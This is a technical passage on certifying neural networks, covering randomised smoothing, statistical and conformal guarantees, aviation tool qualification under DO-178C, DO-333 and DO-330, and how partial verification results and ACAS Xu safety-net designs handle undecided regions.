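Nobody can calculate the exact probability of a class for a real network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues' procedure uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common class. It then draws 100,000 new copies, counts how often that class appears, and calculates a lower bound p on the class's probability. This bound is wrong with probability at most α, the error level (unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN). If p is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it returns "abstain".

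"Abstain" is this method's form of "unknown". It can mean that no class has a clear majority under noise, or that the sample was too small to establish one. More samples help only in the second case.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Suppose all 100,000 copies receive the same class and α is 0.001. The best available lower bound is

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993,

which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. This would be the result even for a network that gives every possible image the same class, whose true radius is infinite. Reaching 4σ would take about 218,000 agreeing samples, and reaching 5σ about 24 million.

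### What the 0.1% refers to

An error level of 0.001 means that if many people certified the same image, each with fresh random noise drawn by the program, on average at most one in 1,000 of them would receive a radius that is too large. A valid radius holds for every image within it, including one chosen by an attacker, so the error level does not mean that 0.1% of those images are misclassified.

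The error level applies to each image separately. Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so up to ten certificates could be wrong on average. A user who wants 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 are right can lower α to 0.0000001 for each image. With 100,000 samples, this change reduces the largest possible radius only from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, and the original network might change its answer after a much smaller alteration. When the smoothed classifier is used, its answer also has to be estimated from samples, and the program that estimates it can abstain. It abstained on 12% of images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 100 samples per image, and on 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can make the program abstain often by changing an image by slightly less than the certified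 radius, to a point where two classes are almost equally common. A certificate therefore limits wrong answers but doesn't ensure that the system will answer, which matters if the system has no safe way to decline.

In return, smoothing scales to larger problems. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs as correctly classified within a radius of 0.5, when no other certified method had proved feasible on ImageNet. The smoothed classifier correctly classified 67% of the unaltered images. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics processor.

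### Trials without a failure

A developer can also sample inputs, run the network on each and count the failures. Suppose 1,000 independent trials produce no failures. If the failure rate were r, the probability of this result would be (1 − r)^1,000, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%. The developer can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 0.3%.

The same calculation gives p in randomised smoothing, but there the probability is over noise that the program generates from an exactly known distribution. In a test of a network, the failure rate is for the distribution the trial inputs came from. If the network is later used on a different mix of inputs, the 0.3% no longer applies.

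The bound is inversely proportional to the number of trials. The 1.5 million simulated encounters in the earlier work on ACAS Xu could have supported a failure rate of at most two in a million if all of them were independent and free of failures. Even then, the result would hold only for encounters that resemble the simulated ones.

A low failure rate also gives little protection against someone who is looking for failures. A counterexample region that spans one thousandth of the permitted range of each of ten inputs fills 10⁻³⁰ of the total volume, so random sampling will almost never hit it. The property "for all x in C, h(x) > 0" would then be false even though the statement about the failure rate is correct.

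### Conformal prediction

NNV's developers added a conformal option because it scales better to large networks and inputs. It relies on a related idea, conformal prediction, which uses known cases to set a limit that a new case will probably fall within. The *coverage* is the probability that it does.

We can draw 99 inputs at random from the region, run the network on each, and record the smallest margin, h. We then draw one more input in the same way. Before we see any results, each of the 100 inputs is equally likely to have the smallest margin, so the chance that the new input has a margin below h is at most 1 in 100. For any network, however large or complicated, h is therefore a lower limit on the new input's margin with at least 99% coverage.

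The argument requires the 100 inputs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the inputs are not if an attacker chooses one of them, or if the first 99 images come from an old camera and the last from a new one.

The 99% is also an average over all the sets of 99 inputs the developer could have drawn. If the set happens to contain only inputs with large margins, the limit will fail more than 1% of the time. The sampling calculation accounts for this risk. If none of the 99 inputs violates the property, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most 3% of inputs drawn in the same way violate it. Both statements come from the same 99 runs, and neither is a proof for the whole region.

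Researchers also combine conformal prediction with smoothing. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with Cohen and colleagues' procedure takes more than 1,500 GPU hours. The paper's method trains another network to predict how often the classifier would output each class under noise, then uses a single round of conformal calibration to turn the predictions into radii. This avoids sampling for each image, but the guarantee then depends on how well the calibration images represent later ones. A user who sees only "certified radius 0.5" can't tell whether the certificate relies on this extra assumption.

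### Attempts to grade guarantees

Cohen and colleagues divide methods that give a firm answer about a region into exact (complete) and conservative (sound but incomplete) ones, and they keep their own results separate from both. When they compare smoothing with an earlier method whose guarantees are deterministic, they call their own figure "approximate" certified accuracy. The label shows that the two curves on their graph don't mean quite the same thing, though many readers will look only at the curves.

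The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to choose and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A developer who follows it still has to state the region, the property and the arithmetic, since these differ between assessments.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world, not just about the network. It combines a model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. The paper includes a scale of verifier strength, on which formal proof ranks above testing. Critics doubt that anyone can build an accurate enough model of the world for the systems that matter most. The drone benchmark has a smaller version of this problem. Its proofs are certain but concern an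 approximation of the drone, and a scale that ranks only the verifier would still place them near the top.

### Rewriting a claim

MetaRoom, another benchmark from the 2026 competition, tests image classifiers for indoor robots. Someone could summarise α,β-CROWN's results on it like this:

> We verified the robot's vision against camera movement.

A reader might take this to mean that the robot recognises objects while it drives around. A version that states every grade would be longer:

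α,β-CROWN checked 100 robustness properties of image classifiers for indoor robots. It proved 93, refuted 6 and left 1 undecided. Each proof concerns one camera position and one very small movement, such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. It shows that the classifier gives the same label to every image whose pixels stay within the ranges calculated for that movement from a 3D scan of the room. The proofs involve no probability, but they apply to the classifiers in exact arithmetic and assume that rounding in the verifier, which used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, did not affect the result. They do not cover larger movements, other camera positions, the classifiers as they run on a robot's hardware, or what the robot does with the labels.

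## Soundness and tool qualification in aircraft certification

Before a system goes into service in civil aviation, engineers must have their claims about it accepted by a certification authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both authorities have rules for when a program's output may replace other checks.

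### How authorities approve airborne software

Most developers of airborne software follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011. The standard aims to determine with "an acceptable level of confidence" that software meets airworthiness requirements, according to AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*. The work required depends on the worst effect a software failure could have.

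| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Every condition, shown to affect its decision on its own |
| B | Hazardous | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set amount |

Software whose failure has no effect on safety belongs to a fifth level, E, and is exempt. Level A has 71 objectives and Level D has 26. Many of the objectives concern verification. Developers must show, for example, that detailed requirements comply with higher-level ones, that every piece of code traces back to a requirement, and that the finished program meets the requirements. They normally do this with reviews and tests.

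### What DO-333 requires of a formal method

RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, changes these objectives for projects that use mathematical proof, letting formal analysis replace some of the reviews and tests. Joyce's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) says the draft was based on the principle that the new evidence should be "at least as good as" a conventional approach. Military Embedded Systems lists three kinds of method that the supplement addresses: deductive proof, model checking (an exhaustive search through a system's possible states) and abstract interpretation. Verifiers that push intervals or zonotopes through a network use abstract interpretation.

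DO-333 requires developers to justify that each method is sound, in the sense already defined, and to write down and justify every assumption in the analysis. Network verifiers often assume that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail even when the verifier makes no error, so a developer would need either a calculated bound on the deployed network's rounding error or an analysis that models the rounding.

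The supplement does not require completeness. A team can prove some properties and use reviews or tests for the objectives its proofs don't meet. Some tests on the real hardware are always required, because a proof about a program doesn't show that the program works on the computer in the aircraft.

Teams that replace tests with proofs lose the information those tests would have given about unexercised code. DO-333 calls for other evidence instead, including that the set of requirements is complete. Completeness is difficult to show for a neural network. The ten ACAS Xu properties describe what the networks should do in a few kinds of encounter, and a network could satisfy all ten and still give bad advice in other encounters.

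### The method and the tool

A proof that a method is sound applies to the mathematics and needs to be made only once. It doesn't show that a particular program carries out the method correctly. According to an abstract from a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, developers must separately qualify the tool and give evidence that the method is sound, a concept that most practising engineers don't understand well. *Tool qualification* means showing that a program is dependable enough for how a project uses it.

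AbsInt, the company that sells Astrée, makes the same distinction. Kaestner and Ferdinand start their argument with a proof that the mathematical specification of an analysis is sound. They then generate the analyser automatically from that specification, which makes programming mistakes less likely. They also supply test kits that customers can use to check the analyser in their own working environment.

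The pooling bug in auto_LiRPA shows why a verifier's implementation must be checked as well as its mathematics. A referee who checked only the mathematics of CROWN's bounds would have found no error.

### The qualification levels of DO-330

A companion standard, DO-330, describes how to qualify a tool. The first step is to decide what an error in the tool could do. DO-178C gives three criteria:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so an error could put a fault into the aircraft. A code generator is an example.
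- **Criterion 2:** the tool checks the software and could miss a fault, and the team also uses its result to justify dropping some other check or development step.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool checks the software and could miss a fault, but it replaces only the check that it automates.

Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives an example of criterion 2. A team tests a model of its software and uses a qualified code generator to turn the model into code. The team then checks the code less because the model passed its tests, so the testing tool meets criterion 2.

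The criterion and the software level together determine one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs). TQL-1 is the strictest.

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

For TQL-5, the user writes *tool operational requirements*, which state what the tool must do in this project, and tests the installed tool against them. The user doesn't need to know how the tool works inside. TQL-4 also requires the tool's developer to write detailed requirements for the tool and verify that it meets them. TQL-3 adds evidence about the tool's design and source code, with tests that execute every statement. For TQL-2, the tests must also cover every outcome of every decision, and for TQL-1 they must meet the same standard as tests of Level A software.

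Vendors sell much of this evidence ready-made. MathWorks' *Tool Qualification* describes a kit that contains qualification plans, operational requirements, test cases, and references for the soundness of formal methods where they apply.

The table sets much stricter requirements for tools that can insert a fault than for tools that can miss one. This makes sense if other checks, such as reviews or tests, may still catch a fault that the tool misses, but fewer of those checks work for a neural network. If a proof is the only strong evidence that a network has no dangerous behaviour in some region, TQL-4 or TQL-5 may be too lenient for the tool that produced it.

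### A verifier that replaces tests in Level A software

Suppose a company wants to put a small collision-avoidance network with five inputs into Level A software. Its test plan divides the input space into 100 regions with ten tests each. A verifier proves the required property in 90 regions, finds a counterexample in two and returns "unknown" for the other eight. The company proposes to drop the 900 tests in the 90 verified regions.

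Those tests are a different check from the one the verifier automates, so criterion 2 applies, which means TQL-4 at Level A. If the company kept the tests and claimed credit only for the analysis, it could argue for criterion 3 and TQL-5.

The operational requirements would have to specify which types of layer the verifier accepts, how large the network can be, what form the properties take, and which processor and number format the verifier uses. PyRAT's claim about rounding, for example, holds only on a CPU. The requirements should also require the verifier to return "unknown" for any layer it doesn't support. The company would probably have discovered the fault in auto_LiRPA if it had set such a requirement for average pooling and tested it with overlapping windows.

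To test a verifier in this way, a company needs properties whose answers it already knows. The networks that Edoardo Manino built from logical formulas and the counterexamples that Zhou and colleagues planted both provide some. A good competition record is weaker evidence, since it may not cover the version or the layers the company uses.

DO-330 also allows alternatives to qualifying a single tool, such as running two dissimilar tools and comparing their results. Pothon defends this approach but reports that a forum of aviation software specialists couldn't agree on it. Dissimilarity would be difficult to show for network verifiers, since even competing tools such as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT can share a library.

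### What happens to the eight unknown regions

The company keeps the 80 tests in the eight undecided regions. It can also split those regions further, try another verifier, or stop the network from being used there. These steps take time, but they don't make the aircraft less safe than it would have been without the verifier. An incomplete tool can therefore qualify. Even SuperSimple would in principle be eligible if its developer could justify its bounds and arithmetic. SobolBox would not be eligible, because its sampling-based "unsat" verdicts could not count as formal proofs under DO-333.

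An error in one of the 90 verified regions is more serious, because the company has dropped the tests that might have revealed it. A programming mistake in the verifier can hide even a violation that fills half the region. Ten tests spread evenly over the region would almost certainly find a violation that large, though they would probably miss a tiny counterexample.

False alarms can still affect safety indirectly, because engineers who have dismissed hundreds of them may also dismiss a genuine warning, like the one Delmas and Souyris found among their last few alarms. Reducing the number of alarms can therefore improve safety as well as save labour.

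### NASA's trials of formal tools

In 2012, NASA commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins to help companies use the new supplement. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* presents the result as an aid to both applicants and authorities. *DO-333 Certification Case Studies* (Cofer and Miller, 2014) describes three worked examples, each using a different class of formal method to meet DO-178C objectives. The examples are demonstrations by experienced avionics companies, not records of an aircraft's approval.

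The presentation *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* gives an example from a flight guidance system. The system has several modes, and its logic determines which one is active. Engineers wrote the logic as a diagram and used a model checker to show that it met its requirements. One requirement was that exactly one mode is active. Another was that the vertical approach mode can be active only when the lateral approach mode is. The proofs counted towards objectives that engineers would otherwise meet by reviewing the detailed requirements by hand.

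Formal tools had rarely gone through qualification, so NASA then asked whether tools like this model checker could pass it. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa simulated the qualification of the model checker Kind 2 from 2014 to 2016. In a parallel study for NASA, Kestrel Technology did the same for Java PathFinder, another model checker, and CodeHawk, which uses abstract interpretation.

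In *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, Tinelli (2015) wrote that these tools are hard to qualify because they are complex, and so prone to error, and because they often depend on other formal tools from outside suppliers. Both reasons apply to neural network verifiers. α,β-CROWN, for example, runs on PyTorch, a general machine learning library. For some benchmarks it also needs Gurobi, a commercial solver whose source code users can't inspect.

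*Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) investigated avoiding this by having the model checker write a proof certificate and qualifying only the program that checks it. A proof checker for network verification that uses exact arithmetic would be a good candidate for qualification. One that calls Gurobi at every leaf would again depend on an outside supplier.

### Why neural networks don't fit DO-178C

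Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains why two of DO-178C's main safeguards fail for neural networks. Traceability is of little use because no single weight or neuron represents a design choice traceable to a requirement. Tests also reach 100% coverage of a network's code so easily that full coverage doesn't reveal unintended behaviour.

The small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) illustrates the second point. At x = −0.5 both ReLUs output zero, and at x = 0.7 both pass their inputs through. These two tests execute every line and take both branches of each ReLU. Each branch depends on a single condition, so the tests also satisfy the Level A criterion. Their outputs, 0 and 0.3, are both below 0.4, so the tests achieve full coverage without revealing that f exceeds 0.4 at x = 0.5, where its value is 0.5.

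Formal verification can find behaviour that coverage misses. Cofer reports that he and his colleagues used Marabou to examine a Boeing collision-avoidance network. When the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away, as the engineers expected. But the analysis showed that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

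Cofer suggests starting with networks that are either unimportant or simple. At Level D, he would allow a company to test the network as a black box, with some information about its training. He would allow a network in software up to Level A if it had a few well-defined numerical inputs and the company could show, by formal methods or other means, that it had no unintended behaviour. Networks that process images could not yet meet the objectives at the higher levels.

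### The ForMuLA project

EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on an industrial network in the ForMuLA project (*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*) and published the results in April 2023. The network estimates how long a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last, and ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance. Collins also offered a version of the problem to the verification competition. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), Collins wanted to give verifier developers a realistic aviation problem.

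Collins tried to verify stability, robustness and monotonicity. Stability means that a small change to the sensor data can't cause a large change in the estimate. Around a test point x₀, it takes the form

|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ τ for every x within δ of x₀,

where τ is the largest acceptable change in the estimate. Robustness, in Cofer's description, concerns inputs near the edge of the conditions for which the company designed the network. Monotonicity concerns a steady trend in the sensor readings and requires the estimate to move in the direction that such a trend implies.

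Global properties are meant to hold for all possible inputs, which was too much to verify at once. In a related paper on the bearing network, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023), Kirov, Rollini and colleagues instead checked a set of local properties, one for each point in the test data. They left for future work the calculation of how well the local properties approximate the global one. Even if a verifier proved every local property, the space between the test points would remain unverified.

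A verifier that combines abstract interpretation with a search for counterexamples by simulation leaves a property undecided if the bounds are too loose and the search finds nothing. EASA concludes that formal methods can help meet several of its objectives for machine learning, but that the tools need to scale better and apply more widely.

An Airbus study (Ducoffe, 2024) shows how a team can reduce the number of undecided cases. The network it describes predicts the stress on aircraft parts from 216 load measurements, and the team checked its stability around 1,000 test points. They first ran a gradient attack to find counterexamples, then used CROWN to try to prove the remaining points stable, and passed whatever was left to a mixed-integer solver. The attack found all the unstable points, about 45% of the total, and only a small number of points reached the solver.

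The steps would need different treatment under DO-330. If the attack fails to find a counterexample, the point goes to the next step, so an error in the attack can't produce a wrong proof. CROWN and the solver would both need qualification, because either can be the last program to examine a point before the team calls it stable.

Collins has since proposed a way to cover the gaps between test points for networks with only a few inputs. According to MathWorks, Collins divides the whole input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a limit throughout each one. This gives a stronger guarantee than checks around test points, but the number of regions grows rapidly with the number of inputs.

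### Rules for machine learning in late 2026

EASA has published its guidance as a series of concept papers. Issue 01 covered Level 1 applications, which assist a human, and Issue 02, published in 2024, added Level 2, in which people and AI systems work as a team. These levels describe the AI system's role and are unrelated to DO-178C's severity levels. The papers set objectives but leave much of the method open. In 2022, EASA launched a research project that used ForMuLA as an input. The project's *MLEAP Final Report* notes that several areas still need research before companies have practical ways to comply.

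In November 2025, EASA issued Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on the trustworthiness of AI, for public comment. The proposal is not binding until EASA completes the rulemaking process.

The industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe have been writing it jointly since 2019, as ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

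Under an outline of the draft that Cofer presented in 2023, developers would first verify the trained network and then show that the version running on the aircraft's hardware has the same properties. If the final text keeps both steps, developers will have to address the difference between theoretical and deployed soundness, because a proof about the trained network in exact arithmetic would complete only the first.

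### Tool confidence in cars

The standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, accounts for the surrounding process more directly. *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* compares how it and DO-330 treat tools. Under ISO 26262, a carmaker first asks whether a fault in the tool could introduce or miss an error in the vehicle. If so, it estimates how likely other steps are to prevent or detect the tool's mistake. The two answers give a tool confidence level from 1 to 3, and a tool at level 1 needs no qualification. A network verifier could miss an error, so its level would depend on how its verdicts are checked and used. If a reliable, independent checker confirmed every proof, the carmaker could argue for level 1. If engineers dropped tests because of unchecked proofs, the verifier would probably be at level 3, and the carmaker would have to qualify it by methods that depend on how dangerous a failure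 could be.

### Whether any network verifier has qualified

No neural network verifier appears to have a publicly documented qualification under DO-330. Companies qualify tools for particular projects and don't have to publish the evidence, so a verifier could have been qualified without a public record.

The missing standard is one obstacle. A tool is qualified for a particular use, so until authorities settle which objectives a proof about a network can meet, a company can't be sure what its verifier has to do. It could still negotiate an agreement with an authority for a single project, but it would bear the cost if the attempt failed.

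The verifiers themselves are the other obstacle. Most are research programs that change between competitions, and each new version requires the company to reassess whether the old evidence still applies. Many assume exact arithmetic and rely on graphics processors, general-purpose libraries and commercial solvers that were not developed for this purpose. A company could avoid many of these problems with a small verifier that rounds outwards on a CPU and supports only a few types of layer. It would return "unknown" more often than the competition winners, but DO-333 does not prohibit that.

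## What an unfinished run still establishes

An "unknown" verdict applies to the whole region, even if the verifier had proved almost all of it when time ran out. The competition that Ladner and colleagues report on gives no credit for the proven part. But a branch-and-bound run also leaves lists of the parts it has proved and the parts still open, with a bound for each. Engineers can use these to decide where a network may operate and where something else has to take over.

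### A region cut into 16 boxes

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 4, and the margin

h(x, y) = 0.9 − ReLU(x + y − 6) + ReLU(x − y).

The property is that h is positive everywhere. A simple verifier cuts the region into 16 boxes with sides of length 1, runs the network at the centre of each box and computes interval bounds.

In 13 of the boxes, x + y never exceeds 6, so the first ReLU is zero. The second is never negative, so h is at least 0.9, which completes the proof for those boxes. The other three boxes lie near the corner (4, 4).

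| Box | Lower bound on h | h at the centre | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from 3 to 4, y from 3 to 4 | −1.1 | −0.1 | Refuted |
| x from 2 to 3, y from 3 to 4 | −0.1 | 0.9 | Open |
| x from 3 to 4, y from 2 to 3 | −0.1 | 1.9 | Open |

A verifier normally stops when it finds a counterexample, but a developer who wants to know where the network works has to let it continue. If the verifier had not tested the point (3.5, 3.5), it would have ended with three open boxes and the verdict "unknown".

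The run supports four claims:

- Every input in the 13 proven boxes, which make up 81.25% of the area, satisfies the property.
- The property is false for the region as a whole, because (3.5, 3.5) violates it.
- The lowest value of h in the region is between −1.1 and −0.1.
- Violating inputs occupy at most three boxes, or 18.75% of the area.

For the two open boxes, the run shows only that h never falls below −0.1. They have the same bound even though only one of them is safe. Cutting the box with the larger x values at x = 3.5 raises the bound to 0.4 in both halves, which proves that box safe. The other box violates the property near its corner at (3, 4), wherever x + y is at least 6.9. This region covers only 0.5% of the box, and the test at the centre did not detect the violation.

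The lowest bound of any box holds for the whole region, because every input lies in some box. A run that stops before proving a requirement therefore still proves a weaker one. Suppose engineers require that a small change in the sensor data never shifts a bearing's estimated life by more than 10 hours, and the run ends with a bound of 12 hours. They have proved that the shift never exceeds 12 hours, and can ask whether the maintenance plan could tolerate that.

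If the verifier splits on the signs of ReLU inputs instead of on the network's inputs, the proven parts are defined by which ReLUs are active, so they aren't boxes. One part might contain every input for which node 12 is active and node 30 is not. Such a part is awkward to describe to an engineer, but a program can check whether an input belongs to it by running the network and reading the two signs. The check is unreliable only when a value is so close to zero that rounding could flip its sign.

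### Reporting the condition

Software researchers have built tools that output this kind of partial result. A model checker normally reports that a program is correct, reports an error or stops without an answer. *Conditional Model Checking* (2011) describes a method that outputs a condition Ψ under which the tool has verified the program. If Ψ is "true", the proof is complete. In one of the paper's examples, the tool can't prove the whole program correct, but its condition covers every state in the branch it verified, and it also reports a path to an error.

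For the network above, the condition would be

x ≤ 2, or y ≤ 2, or (x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 3).

After the extra cut at x = 3.5, it becomes simpler and covers 14 boxes: x ≤ 2, or y ≤ 3.

A conditional model checker can also take a condition as input and skip the parts it excludes. A second tool can therefore start where the first one stopped, which helps a team make the most of a fixed time or memory limit. The paper also uses conditions to recheck a program faster after a small change. This would help less with neural networks, because retraining usually changes most of the weights, and a bound computed with the old weights proves nothing about the new ones.

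### Measuring what remains

Every input in the proven boxes is safe, but some safe inputs may lie outside them, so the boxes together form an *under-approximation* of the set of safe inputs. Further splitting can enlarge this region but not shrink it.

Linear bounds can enlarge it without any splitting. CROWN's lower bound on h is a linear function of the inputs, and even if that function is negative somewhere in a box, it proves the property wherever it is positive. In the open box with x from 2 to 3, the triangle's upper line over the first ReLU gives

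h ≥ 0.9 − (x + y − 5)/2,

which is positive whenever x + y is below 6.8. This proves 98% of the box. The same method proves all of the other open box and 40.5% of the refuted one. The unproven area falls from 18.75% of the region to 3.8%.

A verifier can limit the violating area from below as well. A single counterexample isn't enough, because a point has no area. The verifier needs a part where an *upper* bound on h is negative, so that every input in it violates the property. On the small square with x from 3.5 to 3.75 and y from 3.75 to 4, the first ReLU is at least 1.25 and the second is zero, so h is at most −0.35. This square is 0.4% of the region. In general,

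refuted volume ≤ unsafe volume ≤ refuted volume + open volume,

where "refuted" now means parts that violate the property throughout. Here the unsafe share is between 0.4% and 3.8%, and the exact value is 2.8%.

An exact count of unsafe inputs is rarely available for a real network. Computing it would also show whether it is zero, which nearly settles the property, so counting unsafe inputs is at least about as hard as verification.

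Random sampling can shrink the estimate further if the user accepts a statistical claim. Suppose the verifier has proved 90% of a region safe, and sampling finds no violation at 299 random points in the open 10%. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of the open volume is unsafe, which is at most 0.1% of the whole region. Sampling the whole region without proofs would take about 3,000 points to reach the same bound.

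None of these shares is the probability of a failure in use. If operators mostly use the network near (4, 4), inputs from the unproven 3.8% could come up all the time. What a partial proof does support is

probability of a violation ≤ probability that an input falls in an unproven part,

and the right-hand side depends on how often each situation occurs, which the verifier can't determine.

For ACAS Xu, the share of the input space that an unfinished run has proven can mislead, because states with a distant intruder fill most of the space and are easy to prove. Overall agreement between the networks and the lookup tables they replace can mislead in the same way. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel et al., 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with their tables. The networks gave the same advice as the table in 92% to 99% of the states where the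 table's advice is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of the states where it is to turn. If 90% of states were clear of conflict, the network with 57% agreement on turns would still match its table in 94% of states overall. These figures count grid points, not verified volumes.

### The hybrid design for ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu tables already contain an answer for every region that a verifier leaves undecided. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) describes a design that uses a neural network wherever a verifier has proved its advice acceptable, and an extract of the original table, the *safety net*, everywhere else. When the system needs an advisory, a check module looks up whether the current state lies in one of the safety net's boxes. If it does, the system reads the advice from the table, and otherwise it runs the network.

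The edges of the boxes come from the table, which stores its scores for a grid of states. With five inputs, the grid gives about 36.8 million boxes. To make the work manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and considered only aircraft that have already lost their vertical separation. That left 304,000 boxes, which vary only in the distance and two angles.

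For each box B, the verifier has to prove that

advisories of the network on B ⊆ advisories of the table on B.

The left side contains every advisory the network gives anywhere in the box, and the right side contains the advisories the table gives at the box's corners. If the table gives "weak left" at some corners and "strong left" at the others, the network may give either, but not "clear of conflict". In 87% of cases the table allows only one advisory, so the network has to match it.

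DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier, first checked all the boxes in about 15 minutes. Two complete solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then worked on the undecided boxes for 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network. Most of these boxes were in areas where ACAS Xu orders a turn. Any box that still has no proof goes into the safety net, whether a solver refuted it or left it undecided. An "unknown" therefore takes up a little memory but doesn't make the advice less safe.

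Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, a presentation by one of the paper's co-authors, lists the proven shares for four kinds of network.

| Network | Proven, 3 inputs | Time | Proven, 5 inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("Reluplex NN") | 84% | 5 days | Not given | More than a year |
| "Adversarial" | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
| "Corner" | 90% | 32 hours | Not given | More than a month |
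| "Deellip" | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

The last label probably refers to a software library for training networks with a small Lipschitz constant. The network with that label has a slightly lower proven share than the "adversarial" one, but checking it took about a fortieth of the time with three inputs and a tenth with five.

The memory saving is large, although the published figures for the safety net disagree. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives about 122 MB and 218 MB for the networks in the two best versions of the design, plus 162 kB and 39 kB for the stored part of the table. Damour and colleagues give about 4 kB for the failed boxes in each version. With either figure, the smaller version needs about 3% of the 4 GB required for the full tables.

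The safety net is this small only because the speeds are fixed. In Pagetti's results for five inputs, the "adversarial" network left about 2.4 million boxes unproven. The 2021 design stores each box as two corner points with four bytes per number, or 40 bytes for five inputs, so the corners alone would take up about 97 MB, nearly as much as the smaller version's networks.

The design also relies on the verifier's soundness. If a proof were wrong, the safety net would leave out that box, and the aircraft would follow the network there. Agreement with the table also doesn't show that the table's advice is good. Damour and colleagues treat the tables as the specification because authorities have recognised their standardisation, and use simulated encounters as a further check. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022)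 fitted the ACAS Xu case to the draft industry standard for machine learning, and warned that parts of their argument may have to change when the standard is final.

### Checking every point

For a network with few inputs, engineers can avoid "unknown" verdicts by limiting the values those inputs can take. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) rounds each input to a fixed grid before it reaches the network. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, and a program can run it on all of them.

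Christensen and colleagues used the same idea to build safety nets for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS Xu, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored a correction for each wrong answer in a table. The networks were right at 99.65% of the points for turns and 97.77% for climbs and descents. The complete system for turns took up 4.76 MiB. The one for climbs and descents took up 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it for the table of corrections. They warn that the state spaces in the full standards are far larger, so these sizes don't predict how much storage a certified system would need.

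The 2021 design's guarantee covers every state inside a proven box, while a check of grid points covers only those points. The aircraft therefore has to replace its measured state with the nearest grid point. The combined system always matches the table at that point, but the measured state may be closer to a danger than the grid point is.

If engineers can list every state, they may not need a network at all. Boniol and colleagues compress the tables with binary decision diagrams, graphs that store repeated patterns only once. A diagram gives the same advice as the table at every grid point, so there is no approximation to verify. It doesn't store the scores behind the advice, but the aircraft doesn't need them to choose an advisory.

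### Falling back at run time

If nobody can check all the boxes in advance, a system could run the verifier during operation. Sensor readings are never exact, so the verifier would check a small box around the current reading that contains every state the aircraft might be in. If the verifier returned "verified" in time, the system would act on the network's output. If it returned "falsified" or "unknown", a simpler backup controller would take over.

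With a sound verifier and a safe backup, loose bounds don't make this arrangement dangerous, but they do make the network available less often. Let r be the share of decisions for which the property really holds throughout the box, and v the share of those that the verifier can prove in time. The backup then takes over in a share

1 − rv

of all decisions. With r = 0.99 and v = 0.9, this is 10.9%. At one decision per second, the system would fall back 392 times an hour, and 356 of those switches would be unnecessary. An aircraft whose backup is to land immediately would never complete a flight. Even with a gentler backup, frequent switching could cause problems of its own, such as advice that changes every few seconds.

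Worse sensors make the boxes larger and the bounds looser, so v falls. It also falls when there is less time for each proof. A collision-avoidance system issues an update about once a second, which leaves far less time than the 2026 competition allowed. It helps that the run-time boxes are usually much smaller than the competition's regions. The hybrid design, however, avoids the time limit by doing its proofs before the flight.

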